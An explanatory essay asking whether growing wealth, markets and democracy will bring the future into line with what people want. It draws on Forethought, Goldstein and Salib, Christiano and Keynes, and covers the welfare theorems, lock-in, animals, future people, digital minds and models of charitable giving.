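# Will growing prosperity bring the future into line with what living people want?

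## What the question asks

Some writers expect the world to come ever closer to the way people want it as civilisation grows richer. They observe that most people want much the same things, including health, freedom, company and a good life, and that wealth helps with nearly all of them. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends this view, arguing that markets under democratic government will keep leading towards good outcomes even as space is settled and AI transforms the economy.

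Others doubt this because economic competition may favour goals that hardly anyone holds, wealth may gradually move to people with unusual aims, and a few early decisions may become permanent before people know what they want. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, points out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. People's agreement on them now is therefore only weak evidence of what they would do once they had plenty of all three.

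Some of this is a disagreement about facts. But some of it arises because people make different predictions in the same words.

### Three senses of convergence

Outcome convergence means that the world increasingly becomes the way people want it to be. Value convergence means that people come to want the same things. A stronger claim than either is that people will converge on correct values. These claims are easy to confuse, as in "we all want the same things really, so the future will be good".

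Outcome convergence does not require people's values to converge. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. Hardly anyone else wants this, so he can buy most of the coins from owners who would rather have his money. Something similar could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people hold common-sense ideas of a good life, and a small group are total utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, each group would get something close to its ideal future without changing its values.

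Agreement does not guarantee that people will get what they want, either. If two neighbours each want the tallest house in the street, at most one of them will get it. Even a society whose members nearly all share one moral view might fail to bring about what that view recommends if its future is evolutionary, meaning that competition and selection explain its course better than anyone's choices do.

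People can also agree on the wrong thing. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the late nineteenth century. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the United States government, the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their views moved towards their neighbours' for reasons that had little to do with which view was right. Another example from the same essay is the slaughter of some 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, this may be a moral catastrophe, yet it has very wide consent. Because chickens neither vote nor trade, a world arranged exactly as people want could still contain a great deal of such suffering.

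What "correct" means here depends on one's view of ethics. A moral realist thinks there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, while a subjectivist may mean only what they would favour after reflection. On either view, people can believe the right thing without acting on it, as when someone thinks they ought to give more to charity but doesn't. Forethought's standard is therefore "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, in which most people with power find the right view and are moved to pursue it. Someone who predicts only outcome convergence does not need to meet that standard.

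### Whose wants count

"What people want" may refer to present people, meaning those alive today, or to living people, meaning those alive at whatever time is under discussion. Over any long period, the two groups differ. In the online discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an essay about what AI should aim for, one participant says that the present is good by its own standards and not by the Ancient Romans', because the Romans could not make their values permanent. A Roman might have found much of modern life disgusting. Each generation could therefore get more of what it wants even if its ancestors would be appalled by the result.

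Anyone who predicts that the future will suit *present* people therefore has to explain how those people would keep their influence over it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers one possibility, that new technology might let people alive today live and hold power indefinitely.

Under the living-people reading, the world can come to match people's wants either because the world changes or because somebody changes the wants. The same essay describes a dictator who can design the next generation. He makes citizens who sincerely endorse his rule, so he doesn't need to watch or coerce them. Everyone then alive would have the world they want. This outcome meets a definition based only on the fit between wants and world, though presumably few optimists would accept it as what they were predicting.

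AI systems make the difficulty much more pressing. Forethought expects that most new beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. If their satisfaction counts, a company could bring the world closer to what "people" want by building a billion machines that are content with the world as it is. Voting raises a similar problem, as Goldstein and Salib note. If each AI had one vote, AIs could quickly outvote humans, and whoever could afford the most computing power could in effect buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely act for a human, or capping AIs' combined share of the vote. If AIs were not counted at all, a rich and busy economy that served mostly AIs would be a failure however well it suited them. Excluding AIs would also be a mistake if some of them have lives that matter.

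### Revealed, stated and idealised preferences

"Want" has several meanings, as a student's use of the video app TikTok shows. She has the app and uses it, so her revealed preference, the one her choices show, is to have it. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Her idealised preference is what she would want after more information, experience and reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a stricter version of this last idea from the philosopher Richard Arneson: the preferences a person would hold after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what these would be.

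The first two can conflict sharply. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) offered American college students real money to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks. Active users wanted $55 on average to leave while everyone else stayed, which suggests that they value the app. But 60% of users were willing to pay to have all the participating students at their university, themselves included, leave together, and the average user would have paid $24. A large share also said that they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok.

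The likely explanation is that being off the app is unpleasant while one's friends are on it. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. They used the same procedure for map apps, where a non-user misses much less, and found that users wanted the product to exist. The students were volunteers, and only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the 60% may not hold for users in general. Still, the reversal occurred within one group of people and came from changing their options.

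This matters for the prediction because markets mostly respond to the choices people make separately. The student already has what she wants if outcome convergence means satisfying revealed preferences one purchase at a time, but she may not if it means satisfying what she and her friends would choose together. Her idealised preference might differ from both. After a year without the app, and with good evidence about what it had done to her sleep and her friendships, she might want it back for half an hour a day.

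### How much, how soon and for how long

People also differ in how much of a thing they want. Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit adds less satisfaction than the one before. Suppose a person's satisfaction from *x* units of land is *x*/(1 + *x*). One unit gives her 0.5, nine give 0.9, and ninety-nine give 0.99. Satiation is the point at which more resources add little, and she is close to it by nine units. She might still take a tenth unit if it were free. Goldstein and Salib point out that bounded preferences in general can approach a limit forever without reaching it, so people still have some reason to trade.

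A preference is linear if twice the resources are always twice as good. Ninety-nine units are then eleven times as good as nine, and no amount would leave the person nearly content. Linear preferences can be noble, such as a wish for as many happy lives as possible, but Forethought also mentions people who might want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items. Whether everybody can be satisfied at once depends heavily on how common linear preferences are and how common they will become.

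Patience means giving later outcomes nearly the same weight as earlier ones. A person who discounts the future by 5% a year gives a benefit in 100 years less than 1% of the weight of the same benefit today. At 0.1% a year, they give it about 90%.

Lock-in is a state in which certain values, institutions or holdings of resources become extremely hard to change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) studies what would become possible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. By its more exact definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction qualifies. The definition does not require that change be impossible, so that it also covers a regime whose rulers could change course but never will.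 It still leaves some vagueness, because it does not specify how much uncertainty is notable.

### Gardens and rockets

Even with all of this settled, "as people want it" has no definite meaning until we decide each person's influence weight, meaning how much their preferences count in shaping outcomes, through wealth, votes or force.

In a group of ten people, nine might own 1 unit of resources each and want gardens, while the tenth owns 91 units and wants rockets. If each person spends their own resources on what they want, 91% goes to rockets and 9% to gardens. If they vote on how to use all 100 units, gardens win nine to one, and a simple majority can put everything into gardens. Each person's preferences are the same in both cases, but their influence changes. Under spending, each gardener has an influence weight of 0.01 and the rocket enthusiast has 0.91, while under voting everyone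 has 0.1.

Whether spending thwarts nine people out of ten depends on how much garden they want. Suppose that one unit buys a decent garden and that the gardeners care only about their own. Then spending gives all ten people what they want, in a world made mostly of rockets, while the vote leaves one person with nothing and nine with far more garden than they can use. Forethought raises a similar concern about majority rule, that a majority may ban things it does not especially value but a minority values highly. If instead the gardeners have linear preferences and want as much of the world as possible to be garden, spending leaves them with 9% of what they hoped for, and no division will satisfy both sides.

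The share of resources that goes to an aim is a poor measure of how many people are satisfied, and so are prices. As Goldstein and Salib concede, economists measure market efficiency by prices, but the same gain may mean much more to a poor person than to a rich one. Their remedy is to tax and transfer, and every advanced liberal country gives people influence partly through their spending and partly through their votes.

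### Christiano's two pictures

The AI researcher Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, distinguished two stories people tell about how the future might turn out well. In one, decision-makers want the best for themselves and have lives worth caring about, and their bargaining with each other produces a world that is good to live in. In the other, some future people have altruistic values and deliberately use their influence to make the world good.

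The stories give people reason to do different work today. Someone who expects self-interest to work well will want effective governments, efficient markets and people who know what makes them happy. Someone who relies on altruists will care more about what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them have.

Christiano gives most weight to the altruists, and suspects that they would account for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. He reasons that self-interested people may build a fine world for themselves, but have little reason to create many more happy people or to ensure that whoever comes next can enjoy being alive. He is still fairly hopeful, partly because he thinks patient people will gain influence over time. He acknowledges that this judgement rests on his own values, on which a world with twice as many happy people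 is twice as good.

The case for altruism is weaker if the future is judged by whether it gives living people what they want, rather than by how close it comes to the best possible future. Goldstein and Salib hold that markets promote social welfare even when participants are selfish, but by welfare they mean the satisfaction of preferences. Forethought accepts that self-interest could make the world vastly better than it is today, but doubts that it would achieve more than a fraction of what is possible. These claims are compatible, because self-interest might be enough for outcome convergence and still fall far short of the best future.

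Writers who expect the world to suit people better and better give different reasons. Some, like Goldstein and Salib, trust markets and democracy to work with whatever values people have. Some expect the rich to run out of things to want for themselves and spend more on others, and Christiano expects patient people to gain influence. Other writers disagree and predict an evolutionary future, or gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour. Others think the long-run future could take many shapes and that early lock-in will decide which. Some hope that reflection will bring people to agree, or that people who never agree will strike bargains. Others would put off permanent decisions until people have had time to find out what they want.

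## The case that markets and democracy will give people what they want

Optimists start from the record of economic growth. Over the past two centuries people have become much richer, and most of what they care about has improved along with their incomes. Optimists disagree about why this happened, and the reason matters for predicting whether it will continue in a civilisation vastly richer than ours.

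### Flow-through effects

In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* that economic development and human empowerment tend to keep producing good effects, many of them unplanned. For example, someone who cares only about women's education might conceivably do best by paying for bednets against malaria, because people who stay healthy can do more for themselves and for others.

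Rich countries do better than poor ones on nearly every measure Karnofsky could think of, including life expectancy, children's nutrition, civil rights and schooling for girls. He added that many feared side effects of technology had shrunk or failed to appear. Sulphur dioxide emissions in the United States, which cause acid rain, rose sharply in the middle of the twentieth century and later fell to much lower levels. He gave governments, activists and donors much of the credit, alongside markets. He tentatively suggested that people who become richer and better informed can turn to problems they previously had to ignore, which would help explain why environmentalism and large-scale foreign aid are recent and are stronger in rich countries.

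Karnofsky admitted that he had done much less research on this than he would have liked. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that a correlation between wealth and good things does not show that wealth causes them. National income per head, for example, is closely correlated with life expectancy and education, but a policy aimed only at income might raise it without improving the other two.

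Ord also pointed out that extra consumption probably brings steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of her consumption *c*, and consumption grows at a constant rate *g*. Then log *c*(*t*) = log *c*(0) + *gt*, so exponential growth in consumption produces only linear growth in satisfaction. Going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 adds only as much satisfaction as going from $1,000 to $2,000. Satisfaction still rises forever, so the optimists could be right, but in a rich society growth might easily matter less than other changes happening at the same time.

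Growth also creates dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Karnofsky (2013) argued in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* that faster development brings both the dangers and the defences sooner, and so shortens the period in which people face the dangers without the defences. He conceded that some technologies add more risk than others, and that going slowly could be safer where people have identified a danger in advance and have a promising plan against it, but he knew of no compelling case of this kind at the time. Christiano was less sure. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, a discussion with Karnofsky and the researcher Carl Shulman that same year, he said that people understood very little about the long-run effects of empowerment.

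The economist Tyler Cowen wants to maximise sustainable growth within the limits of human rights, using a measure of wealth that includes leisure and the environment. In a 2019 essay for Cato Unbound, he calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point less a year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no better off than Mexicans. Adding two points to a growth rate makes income three times what it would otherwise have been after about 55 years. Cowen thinks that once people are comfortable, someone who cares only about happiness has fairly modest reasons to want more wealth, but the reasons are much stronger for someone who also values creativity, discovery and tolerance, since richer societies tend to have more of all three.

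Cowen says the weakest point in his argument is the fear that progress is temporary and that societies eventually fall back. The historical record cannot rule this out, and all of it comes from societies far poorer than those the optimists have in mind. Anyone who expects the pattern of progress to continue needs some idea of what produces it.

### What prices reveal

Goldstein and Salib credit liberalism's combination of markets and democracy. They begin with Karl Marx, who observed real trends in early industrial economies, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his day. They think Marx failed to allow for responses by voters and markets, such as the welfare state. They apply the same thought to the far future, asking whether the premises of the textbook arguments for both institutions would still hold.

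Their first argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of what a planner would need to know is tacit, meaning that people know it but can't put it into words. A woman may not know how much a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. In his later work, Hayek suggested that this knowledge may not even exist until she chooses. So even an AI planner that combined information far better than Soviet officials did might lack the information it needed.

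This argument assumes that in a much richer world people will still face prices and make their own choices. But they may hand many of these choices to AI agents. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal agent that negotiates for its owner with millions of other agents, taking into account that she will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. Prices would then reflect the agent's model of her, including any mistakes in it. Even people who choose for themselves may not get what they want, as with the students who kept TikTok mainly because their friends had it.

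### The welfare theorems and their conditions

The second argument is that markets allocate goods efficiently. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market reaches such an allocation if everything people care about has a price and nobody is powerful enough to set prices.

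The proof is short. Suppose some other way of dividing up the goods would be better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she can afford at current prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their current one. The new division would then cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, which is impossible.

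This proof assumes that no one is ever completely satiated, which becomes doubtful as people get richer. If Bob were satiated, he might be just as happy with a cheaper bundle, and the market could leave him with wealth that he wouldn't miss and that would help Ann. Goldstein and Salib suggest that preferences may approach a limit without reaching it, in which case the theorem would still hold. But then the last million dollars might do almost nothing for Bob and a great deal for Ann, and the allocation would still count as efficient.

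Efficiency is a weak standard. If one person owned everything and had some use for all of it, the result would be efficient. But by the second welfare theorem, which requires somewhat stronger conditions, a market can reach any efficient allocation if people start with the right holdings, so a government can redistribute wealth and leave the rest to trade. Goldstein and Salib conclude that in a market without failures, even a superintelligent planner devoted to human welfare could not make everyone better off. At most it might reach the preferred distribution more cheaply.

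In the textbook version of the second theorem, the government redistributes through lump sums, which do not depend on anything a person does. Taxes on income or investment, by contrast, may discourage people from working or saving. Cowen opposes redistribution where it damages growth, while Goldstein and Salib treat it as an ordinary liberal remedy. The theorem leads to good outcomes in a much richer world only if governments remain able and willing to redistribute on a large scale.

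### Where markets fail

Goldstein and Salib examine four market failures that could prevent this. One is concentration, since whoever reaches space first might claim most of what is there. They reply that first owners often lose their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates world markets today. They add that an owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, but this assumes that substitutes are possible. Buyers also have to pay the first owner, so a resource can pass to whoever values it most and still leave that owner immensely rich. And Rockefeller's Standard Oil is a poor example of markets correcting themselves, because the government broke it up.

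Externalities are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Goldstein and Salib expect most harmful ones to remain local, like the risk of a car crash, while scientific discoveries can benefit everyone. A discovery that costs a billion dollars costs a dollar per person in a population of a billion, and a tenth of a cent per person in a population of a trillion. Harms that spread as widely as discoveries, perhaps including an engineered plague, would undermine this argument.

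They also expect people to settle more of these conflicts by bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result whoever held the legal rights. Suppose a factory's smoke does $150,000 of damage a year to its neighbours, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. If the factory is liable, it will buy the filter. If it isn't, the neighbours will gain by paying for the filter themselves. In practice, they may face obstacles known as transaction costs, such as finding each other, agreeing on how to split the bill and trusting the factory to keep its word.

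AI could make transaction costs much smaller. In Krier's version, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter the street, and each lorry's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically, but they note that firms will design the agents and make money from them. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents as people's faithful representatives. The argument depends heavily on agents being faithful, because the family's agent might settle for too little if it earned commission from the haulage company.

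Easy bargaining doesn't solve everything, even if the agents are loyal. Neighbours who cannot raise $100,000 will go on breathing smoke if the law lets the factory pollute. Krier therefore wants everyone to have equal weight in negotiations over some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood. He also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later, so some bargains that would benefit everyone will never happen.

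The fourth failure is short-sightedness. Investors who expect to be dead in a century have little personal reason to care about the century after. Goldstein and Salib argue that if people come to live for millennia, even selfish people will want the distant future to be good, since they expect to be there. This also requires patience, since someone who discounted the future heavily could live for ten thousand years and neglect nearly all of them.

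Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that long-lived people might also invest mainly in things that only they can enjoy, but they hope that some investments will benefit others too. Someone who pays for research now would live to enjoy centuries of faster growth, and everyone born in the meantime would share in it. On their account, people born later would benefit from new medicines and machines, but not from a private estate that its owner intends to keep forever.

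### What elections add

Many of these remedies require a government that wants to use them. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power, to explain why democratic leaders would want to. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support is enough to keep the leader in office.

Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If she needs only 1,000 supporters, she can give each of them $1 million. If she needs 10 million, she can give each only $100. Suppose the same money could build hospitals worth $500 to every resident. The hospitals would then win more loyalty than cash if she needs 10 million supporters, but not if she needs 1,000. More generally, if she has a budget of *B* and needs *W* supporters, spending it on a public good worth *v* to each of them is the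 better way to buy support when *v* is greater than *B*/*W*.

Greater wealth alone does not change this result, because if the budget and the value of the public good both grow a thousandfold, the leader faces the same choice. But the model assumes that leaders will still need large numbers of people. In an interview about their paper, Goldstein and Salib discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could free an autocrat from needing a human coalition. Much of the worry about gradual disempowerment is based on the same danger.

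Voting can also make promises believable. In a model by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, the rich would sometimes rather share their wealth than face a revolt, but the poor expect them to stop sharing once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because the rich cannot easily take it away. The model depends on a credible threat of revolt, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether that threat will persist, since new technology might help states detect rebels or give ordinary people access to more powerful weapons.

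Acemoglu himself, however, told Prospect that liberal democracy promised shared prosperity, good public services and a voice for citizens, and that these promises have been broken across the world in recent decades. The model explains why elites give people the vote, not how well governments perform afterwards. His account therefore doesn't refute the model, but it does suggest that a country can keep its elections and still disappoint most of its voters.

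Goldstein and Salib put less weight on the idea that crowds of voters are wise. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 65% of the time, and that chance approaches 100% as more such voters are added. Once technology allows individual forecasters to be very accurate, combining their votes adds little accuracy.

They expect error correction to matter more. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Governments will make more mistakes as the future departs further from anything people have experienced, so error correction will become more useful. It works for mistakes that voters can see and a later government can reverse, as long as some of the people who suffer from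 them, or who care about those who do, have enough votes to matter.

### Those without money or votes

Chickens don't trade or vote, so a hen's wish to get out of her cage affects the price of eggs only if some human also wants her out.

Hens are also the clearest exception to the record of improvement. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. By 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, as Forethought notes in *Convergence and Compromise*. The past century was the richest in history, but it may well have been the worst for these animals. Cowen concedes that growth may not be good for animals, and that his theory gives little guidance on how to weigh their interests against ours.

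People who care about hens can act for them, but they may not act enough. Suppose a reform of egg farms costs $1 million, and a million people would each be glad to pay $3 for it. The reform is worth three times its cost to them, yet each person would rather keep her money and let the others pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons. It describes an initial hope that AI would let people fund such goods by voluntary contract, but finds that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent even where bargaining is easy. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that they would owe nothing towards it.

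A government can solve this by taxing everyone a dollar, if a majority wants the reform. Goldstein and Salib can fairly reply that this is what democracy is for. But the hens' welfare then depends on how many voters sympathise with them. Forethought points out that past victories over discrimination and cruelty came largely because the victims protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do these things, and growing prosperity won't change that.

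People not yet born are in a similar position. They cannot buy shares in companies whose products they will need or vote against a government that is using up their resources. Politicians sometimes plan ahead, but Barrett and Schmidt observe in *Longtermist political philosophy* that political debate is typically limited to the near and medium term, even on climate change. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt defends a liberalism that would restrict the freedom of people alive now, within limits, to protect the freedom of those who come later. This would help, but voters at the time would still have to agree to the restrictions.

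Digital minds could in principle own property and vote. Goldstein and Salib propose giving legal rights and duties to AIs that have their own goals, so that they can make contracts and go to court. These rights would protect an AI that wanted better treatment, but would do much less for one designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. If such a life is bad even though the AI enjoys it, markets and elections won't reveal the problem, because the AI will willingly sign the contract and vote in its employer's favor.

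### What self-interest leaves undone

Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. Hardly anyone has ever set out to make the whole world rich, yet the world became much richer, because trade usually benefits both sides. One might hope that people pursuing their own good will produce a good world in the same way.

Forethought doubts that the comparison holds. Somebody always owns wealth and gains from having more of it, but some of the best things a civilisation could do might benefit nobody who gets to decide. For example, parents might get $80,000 worth of happiness from another child but have to spend $100,000 on raising her. Her life might be worth millions to her, so she would gladly pay the missing $20,000 if she existed, but she can't bargain before she exists. On views that value creating happy lives, not having her is an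 enormous missed opportunity, and low transaction costs do not remove it.

Makers of digital minds may be able to recover their costs by keeping what the minds earn. That would give them a reason to create more minds and to favour the ones that work hardest, whether or not those minds are happy. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano worries that most resources could go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival and feel no joy. He thinks selfish behaviour would avoid this only if productive minds were always happy, and he sees no reason to believe that they must be.

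Some theories of ethics imply that selfish people would come to want what is good. If goodness is a quality of certain experiences, and anyone who has such an experience tends to recognise it as good, then selfish people would gradually discover the same wonderful experiences and fill their lives with them. Forethought gives this view some credence, but points out that the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, so people who wanted them to exist would have to create them for someone else.

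Goldstein and Salib claim that markets work even among selfish people. They are answering the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assumes that a good future requires agents who care about good things to hold at least some power. A chemist who wants only to be rich still cures the people who buy her drug. The argument is convincing for people who can buy things, and history gives it plenty of support. But it does not show that anyone will spend money to help hens or to bring happy people into existence.

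Goldstein and Salib favour a future with far more people than today, all of them far richer. They can argue that others have one selfish reason to want it, because a larger population makes more discoveries and splits their cost among more people. But this reason no longer holds if machines that feel nothing can make the discoveries instead.

They also argue only that liberalism is better than other systems, not that it will achieve most of what is possible. In one of their examples, a small group with good values could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a future half as good as the best feasible one. Keeping markets and democracy would guarantee a future 45% as good as the best. The coup would achieve only 10% on average, so they would keep democracy. They say they would still support liberalism if it led to a future only 10% as good as the best, as long as no other system did better.

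This defence also equates welfare with satisfying preferences. On other theories, a life goes well because it contains pleasure, friendship or art, whether or not the person wants them. Goldstein and Salib accept that if one of these theories is right and people's values become permanent, markets might keep efficiently supplying the wrong things. For example, if someone invented a safe machine for producing bliss, many people would probably refuse to use it. The market would supply what they preferred instead, and a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would say they were worse off.

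## The case that richer people will spend more on the good of others

Markets will help hens and people not yet born only if somebody with money wants to help them. Many people have a weak wish to help, but they also need their money for things like rent. According to the satiation argument, they will act on that wish once they are rich enough, even if their values never change.

The argument has three premises. The first is that people soon get enough of what they buy for themselves. The second is that concern for others fades much more slowly, because there is nearly always another sick child, and curing her matters about as much as curing the last one. The third is that people spend each extra dollar where it does most for what they care about. If all three hold, someone who cares only slightly about strangers will eventually spend most of a growing fortune on them. Forethought accepts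 the logic but concludes more cautiously that great wealth will go to whichever wants fade most slowly, which need not be altruistic.

### A model of giving

Suppose a person's utility is

U = ln(*c*) + *a* · *x*

where *c* is what she spends on herself and *x* is what she spends on others. An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/*c*, which shrinks as *c* grows. An extra dollar given away always adds *a*. She will therefore spend on herself until 1/*c* has fallen to *a*, which happens when *c* reaches 1/*a*, and give away everything beyond that.

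Let *a* be one millionth per dollar, so that her own spending stops at $1 million. If she has $100,000, a dollar spent on herself is worth at least ten times as much to her as a dollar given away, so she gives nothing. If she has $10 million, she gives $9 million, or 90%. With $1 billion, she gives 99.9%. Her utility function is the same in all three cases, though an observer might think she had become a much better person.

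In this model, dividing wealth more equally can reduce giving. Suppose a hundred people have $100,000 each instead of one person owning the whole $10 million, and they all care about the same cause, whoever pays for it. None of them gives anything, although a single owner would have given $9 million. But if they could vote for a tax that all of them had to pay, a dollar from each would buy $100 of help. Each would then want to keep only $10,000, and together they would give $9 million. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tries several other utility functions in which selfish spending has diminishing returns. People acting alone spend the least on shared causes, but whether a single owner or a well-organised crowd spends more depends on the exact function.

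### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only because meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that absolute needs might soon be met, and people would then prefer to put their energies into other things. He expected that a fifteen-hour working week would be enough for most people, and that they would come to regard the love of money for its own sake as a sort of illness.

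Keynes mostly expected people to take their abundance as leisure rather than give it away. But he also made the satiation argument, that it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. He had misgivings about the rich of his own day, whom he described as an advance guard sent ahead into the promised land. He thought most of those with an independent income and no ties or duties had failed disastrously to find a good way to live.

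Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as Keynes expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. Lindsey (2023) gives the American figures in *The next level of rich*. The factory week shrank from 60 hours at the end of the nineteenth century to 40 over the first decades of the twentieth. Paid hours over a lifetime fell by a third between 1880 and 1995, partly because people stayed in school longer and retired earlier. In recent decades, though, the highest earners have worked longer hours than before.

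One explanation is that most people are still not rich enough for the forecast to apply to them. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Lindsey agrees that a middle-class life still takes constant effort, and that one financial setback can end it. But this can't explain why top earners work long hours. Lindsey suggests that they enjoy absorbing work and measure their success by their incomes. For everyone else, new products and rising standards for a decent life have made extra income worth working for.

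American household budgets offer a more direct test of whether people run out of things to buy. Food took 29.7% of consumer spending in 1950 and 12.4% by the time Lindsey wrote, while clothing fell from 11.5% to 2.6%. Lower prices account for part of these declines, but people also seem to get enough of particular things. They spent the money on other things for themselves, including housing, which rose from 27.2% to 33.8%. People may tire of each good in turn but keep spending as long as somebody keeps inventing new ones.

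Suppose new luxuries double the value of personal spending in the model, so that the first term becomes 2 ln(*c*). The woman will then spend $2 million on herself before she starts giving. One such change only delays her giving, but if the value of personal spending keeps rising as fast as her wealth, the share she gives will never rise.

### Wants that keep pace with wealth

Some selfish wants might not weaken as people get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a person for whom 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000. Someone else might want as many blissful copies of herself as she could afford.

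The model can include such a want as a term *b* · *s*, where *s* is the money she spends on copies of herself. If *b* is two millionths, twice as large as *a*, she spends $500,000 on ordinary comforts and everything beyond that on copies. She gives nothing, however rich she becomes. The same would happen if *b* were only 1% larger than *a*, because neither want weakens as she spends more on it, so she puts every remaining dollar into the stronger one. This result is as extreme as the original 99.9%, and which of the two the model produces depends on *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured. Today's spending tells us little about *b*, since no one can buy such copies yet.

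Keynes's relative needs raise a similar difficulty. Economists call the things that meet them positional goods, because their value depends on having more or better than other people. In Forethought's example, the owner of a galaxy wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Sports teams are a smaller case that already exists. *Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026) counts 201 billionaires who own a direct stake in one, and a league has only one champion however much its owners spend. The wealth-data company Altrata estimates that people with more than $30 million spend $290 billion a year on luxury goods. Some of that surely pays for comfort and good workmanship, but any spending meant to outdo other people could grow without limit.

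People also have ideological aims, such as spreading a religion or glorifying a nation. These may fade as slowly as concern for others, and people may give up a great deal for them without doing much good for anyone else. Even ordinary charity follows the donor's idea of what would help. The 50 biggest American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Michael Bloomberg gave 19% of it. If the rich gave nearly everything away, the world might match the wishes of a few hundred donors much better than those of the people they meant to help. Cash gifts would partly avoid this, because the recipients could decide how to use them.

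A linear selfish want doesn't rule out spending on others if people can act together. Forethought imagines ten billion people who share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is her spending on basic needs, *y* is her spending on copies of herself, and *g* is everyone's total spending on something they all value a little, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Acting alone, she spends $400 on basics, the point at which another dollar of them is worth only 0.025 to her. The other $9,600 goes on copies and nothing goes to the shared good. But if everybody contributes a dollar, the shared good receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to each of them, twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies. They would all do better to keep $100 for basics and contribute $9,900. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505, by her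 own selfish standards.

With these numbers, this requires more than five billion people who all value the same thing. It also requires taxation or something like it to prevent free-riding.

### What rich people give now

People may behave as if they had set aside a fixed share of their income for others, rather than moving money to wherever the next dollar does most good. Forethought observes that people who learn that some charities achieve an enormous amount per dollar rarely give more as a result. The utility function ln(*c*) + *k* ln(*x*), where *c* is spending on oneself and *x* is spending on others, produces this behaviour because the value of an extra dollar falls at the same rate for both kinds of spending. A person with this utility function gives a share *k*/(1 + *k*) at every level of wealth, so if *k* is 0.01 she gives about 1%, whether she has $100,000 or $1 billion.

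That is close to the world average. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), a survey of 105 countries, found that people gave 1% of their income. The previous year's survey (Charities Aid Foundation, 2025) put giving at 1.45% of income in low-income countries and 0.7% in high-income ones. This is the opposite of what the satiation argument predicts, but wealth may not be the cause. People in rich countries also support strangers through their taxes, which the survey doesn't count as giving. Giving was more than three times higher in countries where over four in five people felt they belonged to their local community, according to Charity Times' *World’s wealthiest continue to be less generous*. Donors in richer countries also gave a higher share of their earnings to charities that work globally.

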